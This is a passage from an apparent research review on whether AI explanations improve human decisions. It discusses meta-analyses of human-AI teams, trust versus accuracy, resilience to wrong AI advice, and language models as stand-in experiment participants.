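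The two averages are less comparable than they look because the researchers defined explained advice differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, while Haag's "unexplained" advice sometimes included one. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Behzad and colleagues suggest that a confidence score can change people's behaviour, so this choice could affect both averages.

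Schemmer and colleagues also found that AI help was more effective on text than on tables of facts. In one of their sources, an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan, the AI outperformed people by much more on biographies than on defendants' records. This larger lead may explain at least part of the advantage of text. If so, that part would be absent from a text task on which people and the AI are equally good.

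### Deciding, creating and who is better at the task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by an effect size of 0.23, so the studies did not on average find complementary performance.

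When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27, but it did better by 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. The gain for creative tasks was not statistically significant by itself, since it was based on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two types of task was (p = .006). Diagnosis, reoffending and income prediction all involve choosing from fixed options, so their disappointing results may not extend to people who write or draw with AI.

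Relative skill mattered even more. The combination beat both sides by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI, and trailed the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the interface, the source of participants and the AI's accuracy the same while the task changed:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
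| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Both tasks probably left similar room for improvement. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, someone who always knew whether to trust their own judgement or the AI's would have scored 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds, about 14 or 15 points above the more accurate of the two working alone. People achieved most of that gain on the birds but none on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain the result, although they did not test it directly.

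If they are right, a bank could measure the accuracy of its loan officers and its AI separately, before building any explanations, to judge which studies apply to it. Studies in which the AI was more accurate than the participants would be a poor guide for a bank whose loan officers are more accurate than its AI.

The same analysis found no significant difference between studies that showed explanations and studies that did not. This is weaker evidence than Haag's, because studies with and without explanations also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, while Haag compared groups within the same study.

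A newer analysis of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, seems to point the other way. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find studies and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) and worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (−0.35). This time, the improvement over people alone was larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = .002).

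Like the earlier result, this one compares people who had AI help with people who had none, so it cannot separate the value of the explanation from the value of the advice. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. Paid online workers also benefited less from AI than other participants did (p < .001). If studies with explanations recruited fewer such workers, the explanations would look more helpful than they were. The finding about online workers is also a reason for caution because much of the research on explanations relies on them.

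### Why trust rises more than accuracy

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Explainability would then account for about 4% of the variation in trust. That may sound negligible, but if the correlation came from comparing two equal groups, one with explanations and one without, it would correspond to an effect size of:

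2 × 0.196 / √(1 − 0.196²) = 0.40

This is more than four times Haag's estimate of the effect on decisions. If both estimates are right, an experiment with 100 people in each group has about an 80% chance of finding that explanations raise trust and about a 10% chance of finding that they improve decisions. Many studies should therefore report higher trust without higher accuracy, even if both effects are the same in every study.

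Higher trust can also change behaviour without improving accuracy much. If people who trust an AI more agree with its advice 5 percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, and it is right 60% of the time, their accuracy rises by only one percentage point. A company that tested the system with a questionnaire would see a clear success, even though a count of correct decisions would probably show no improvement.

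The direction of the effect on trust also seems more consistent. I² is 78% for the correlation, against 50% for Haag's comparison, but it measures the share of variation that is not due to chance rather than the size of the differences. Based on the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a new study should usually lie between about 0 and 0.4. A designer could expect explanations to raise trust on most new tasks, or at least not to lower it, but could be much less confident that they would improve decisions.

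This pooled correlation is weaker evidence than Haag's average. Atf and Lewis required studies to report statistics typical of questionnaires, so many participants may have rated both how explainable a system was and how much they trusted it. People who like a system tend to rate it highly on everything, which would produce a correlation even if explanations had no effect. Atf and Lewis also say they excluded qualitative studies, yet they describe 30 of their 90 studies as measuring trust through methods such as interviews and observation. The true effect of explanations on trust could therefore be well below 0.40.

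### How much harm does wrong advice do?

An average effect on accuracy mixes cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) proposes measuring separately how much of their ability people keep when the advice is bad, and applies the method to data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants in total. (This is a different Liu from the one who tested defendants and biographies.)

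In the first, people chose chess moves with AI advice. For one group, the share of good advice fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th of 30 trials. These participants had made good final choices 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the change. The figure dropped to 20.8% in the next five trials and recovered to 32.8% in the last five. Liu's score is the average share of the earlier performance that remained:

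(20.8 / 69.6 + 32.8 / 69.6) / 2 = 38.5%

People's choices before seeing the advice did not get noticeably worse, so the advice caused the drop. People had begun to adapt, but only about 8% of those Liu could score individually had returned to 90% of their earlier level by the end.

For studies in which wrong advice appears only now and then, Liu compares people's answers before and after they see it. The table covers only cases where the AI was wrong:

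| Task | Participants | Right before advice | Right after advice | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 244 non-experts | 51.2% | 34.0% | −17.2 |
| Dermatology | 223 professionals | 51.0% | 43.9% | −7.1 |
| Trip planning | 258 online workers | 47.3% | 45.7% | −1.6 |

Wrong advice did harm in all three tasks, although the harm in trip planning was close to zero. The size of the harm in one task did not predict its size in another. A forecast for dermatology based on the art result would have overestimated the harm by ten points.

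The published figures show where the difference came from. When the AI is wrong and there are two options, the loss is the share of people who start out right multiplied by the share of those who switch:

art: 51.2% × 33.4% = 17.1 points

dermatology: 51.0% × 14.9% = 7.6 points

These closely match the measured losses, and differ slightly because Liu averaged the switching rates over participants. The two groups were equally accurate before they saw the advice, so almost all of the difference between them came from how willing they were to change their minds.

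The professionals were not necessarily better at recognising bad advice, because they also followed good advice less often. When they had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts. Both groups gave up right answers for wrong advice at least as often as they gave up wrong answers for right advice. The professionals appear to be the same 223 dermatologists who, according to the nurse study, relied more on right advice than on wrong advice. That difference disappears when only changes of mind are counted.

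In the art study, people who were better at resisting wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right (correlation −0.42). Liu therefore recommends reporting results for both wrong and right advice, so that a design does not look resilient merely because it makes people ignore the AI.

The trip-planning study shows why the first answer matters. When the AI's advice was wrong, final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task, and people seemed much more vulnerable in the complex versions. The effect of complexity was no longer significant once Liu accounted for people's first answers, so most of the apparent failure to resist the AI came from the difficulty of the task.

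Liu tested the effect of explanations only in the fifth study, on logical reasoning, where they made no detectable difference to performance when the advice was wrong (p = .98). A tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance to judge it better, but it did not protect participants from wrong advice either. This matches the results for stated trust, which improved without people making better decisions.

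Liu's method works on very different tasks, but Liu analysed each dataset separately and did not use one to predict the results of another. The calculation above suggests that an organisation could estimate how much damage wrong advice would do by running a small pilot with its own staff. The pilot would measure how often staff are right alone and how often they switch when the AI disagrees.

### Language models as stand-in participants

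A cheaper approach is to run the experiment on language models first. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five human studies of explanations and gave them to 14 models, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Opus 4.8. They expected the different explanations to come out in the same order for models as for people, but not with the same scores.

One of the five studies was the think-aloud study of incomes and biographies by Chen and colleagues. The original cases were not available, so Kenny and colleagues built similar ones in which the AI's advice was correct about 62.5% of the time. Each model judged 416 cases per task under three conditions: without advice, with advice and feature weights, and with advice and two similar past cases.

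On the income task, people did best with similar cases, next best alone, and worst with feature weights. The orders from all 14 models correlated positively with this one, and for eight models the 95% interval was entirely above zero. Four models reproduced the order exactly.

This result is weaker evidence than it would be with more conditions, because three conditions can be ordered in only six ways. A random order matches the human one exactly one time in six and correlates positively with it half the time. Nine of the models scored 0.5, meaning they put one of the three pairs in the wrong order. Still, 14 positive results out of 14 would be very unlikely if the models' orders were random and independent. The orders were not fully independent, since the models were given the same cases and were probably trained on much of the same text.

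On the biography task, the models were already so accurate without advice that advice and explanations could help little. Kenny and colleagues therefore moved that result to an appendix and treated the income task as the main test. The paper is inconsistent about whether its summary scores average the two tasks, but a single ranking of three conditions can produce the published values, so they probably cover income alone. The reason for setting the biographies aside is sensible, but the method still failed on one of the two tasks, and the researchers chose the main test after seeing that failure.

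This failure will probably affect more tasks as models improve, because a model is a useful stand-in for people only if the task is about as hard for it as it is for them. Models may remain useful for longer on tasks like predicting reoffending than on tasks like reading a biography, because the facts do not determine whether someone will reoffend, and even a perfect reader would sometimes be wrong.

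Small differences between explanations are also a problem. Kenny and colleagues show that a model is certain to put two explanations in the right order if:

difference between the model's errors < difference between people's average scores

Here, a model's error is the gap between its average score and people's average score with the same explanation. Suppose people are right 71% of the time with one explanation and 61% with another, as in the income study. A model that scores 8 points too high on the first and 3 points too high on the second still gets the order right, because its errors differ by 5 points and people's scores by 10. If people's scores differed by only one point, the same model could easily get the order wrong. In 26 comparisons from four of the studies, more models agreed with people on the order when people's scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.54). Haag's pooled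 effect of explanations over plain advice is less than one point on the scale used above, and models are least dependable as stand-ins for people when differences are that small.

The experiment did not test that comparison, because its control condition had no AI advice. The models' rankings therefore mix the effect of advice with the effect of explanations. The human ranking is also uncertain, because it comes from 13 people on each task and some differences between conditions were not significant.

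Models and people also differ in how much attention they give to explanations. A model processes every explanation it receives, and the prompts told each model to reason step by step. Chen and colleagues' participants were unusually similar to the models in this respect because they were thinking aloud, but people in the dropout study often skipped the explanations. Using a model in place of people may therefore show how useful an explanation could be to a careful reader, but not whether busy staff would read it.

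Kenny and colleagues recommend using the method alongside human studies, for example to decide which of many designs to test on people. So far, the evidence for even this use comes from studies whose human results were already known. A stronger test would be to publish the models' rankings first and then run the experiment on people, preferably with a task and a form of explanation that nobody has tried before.
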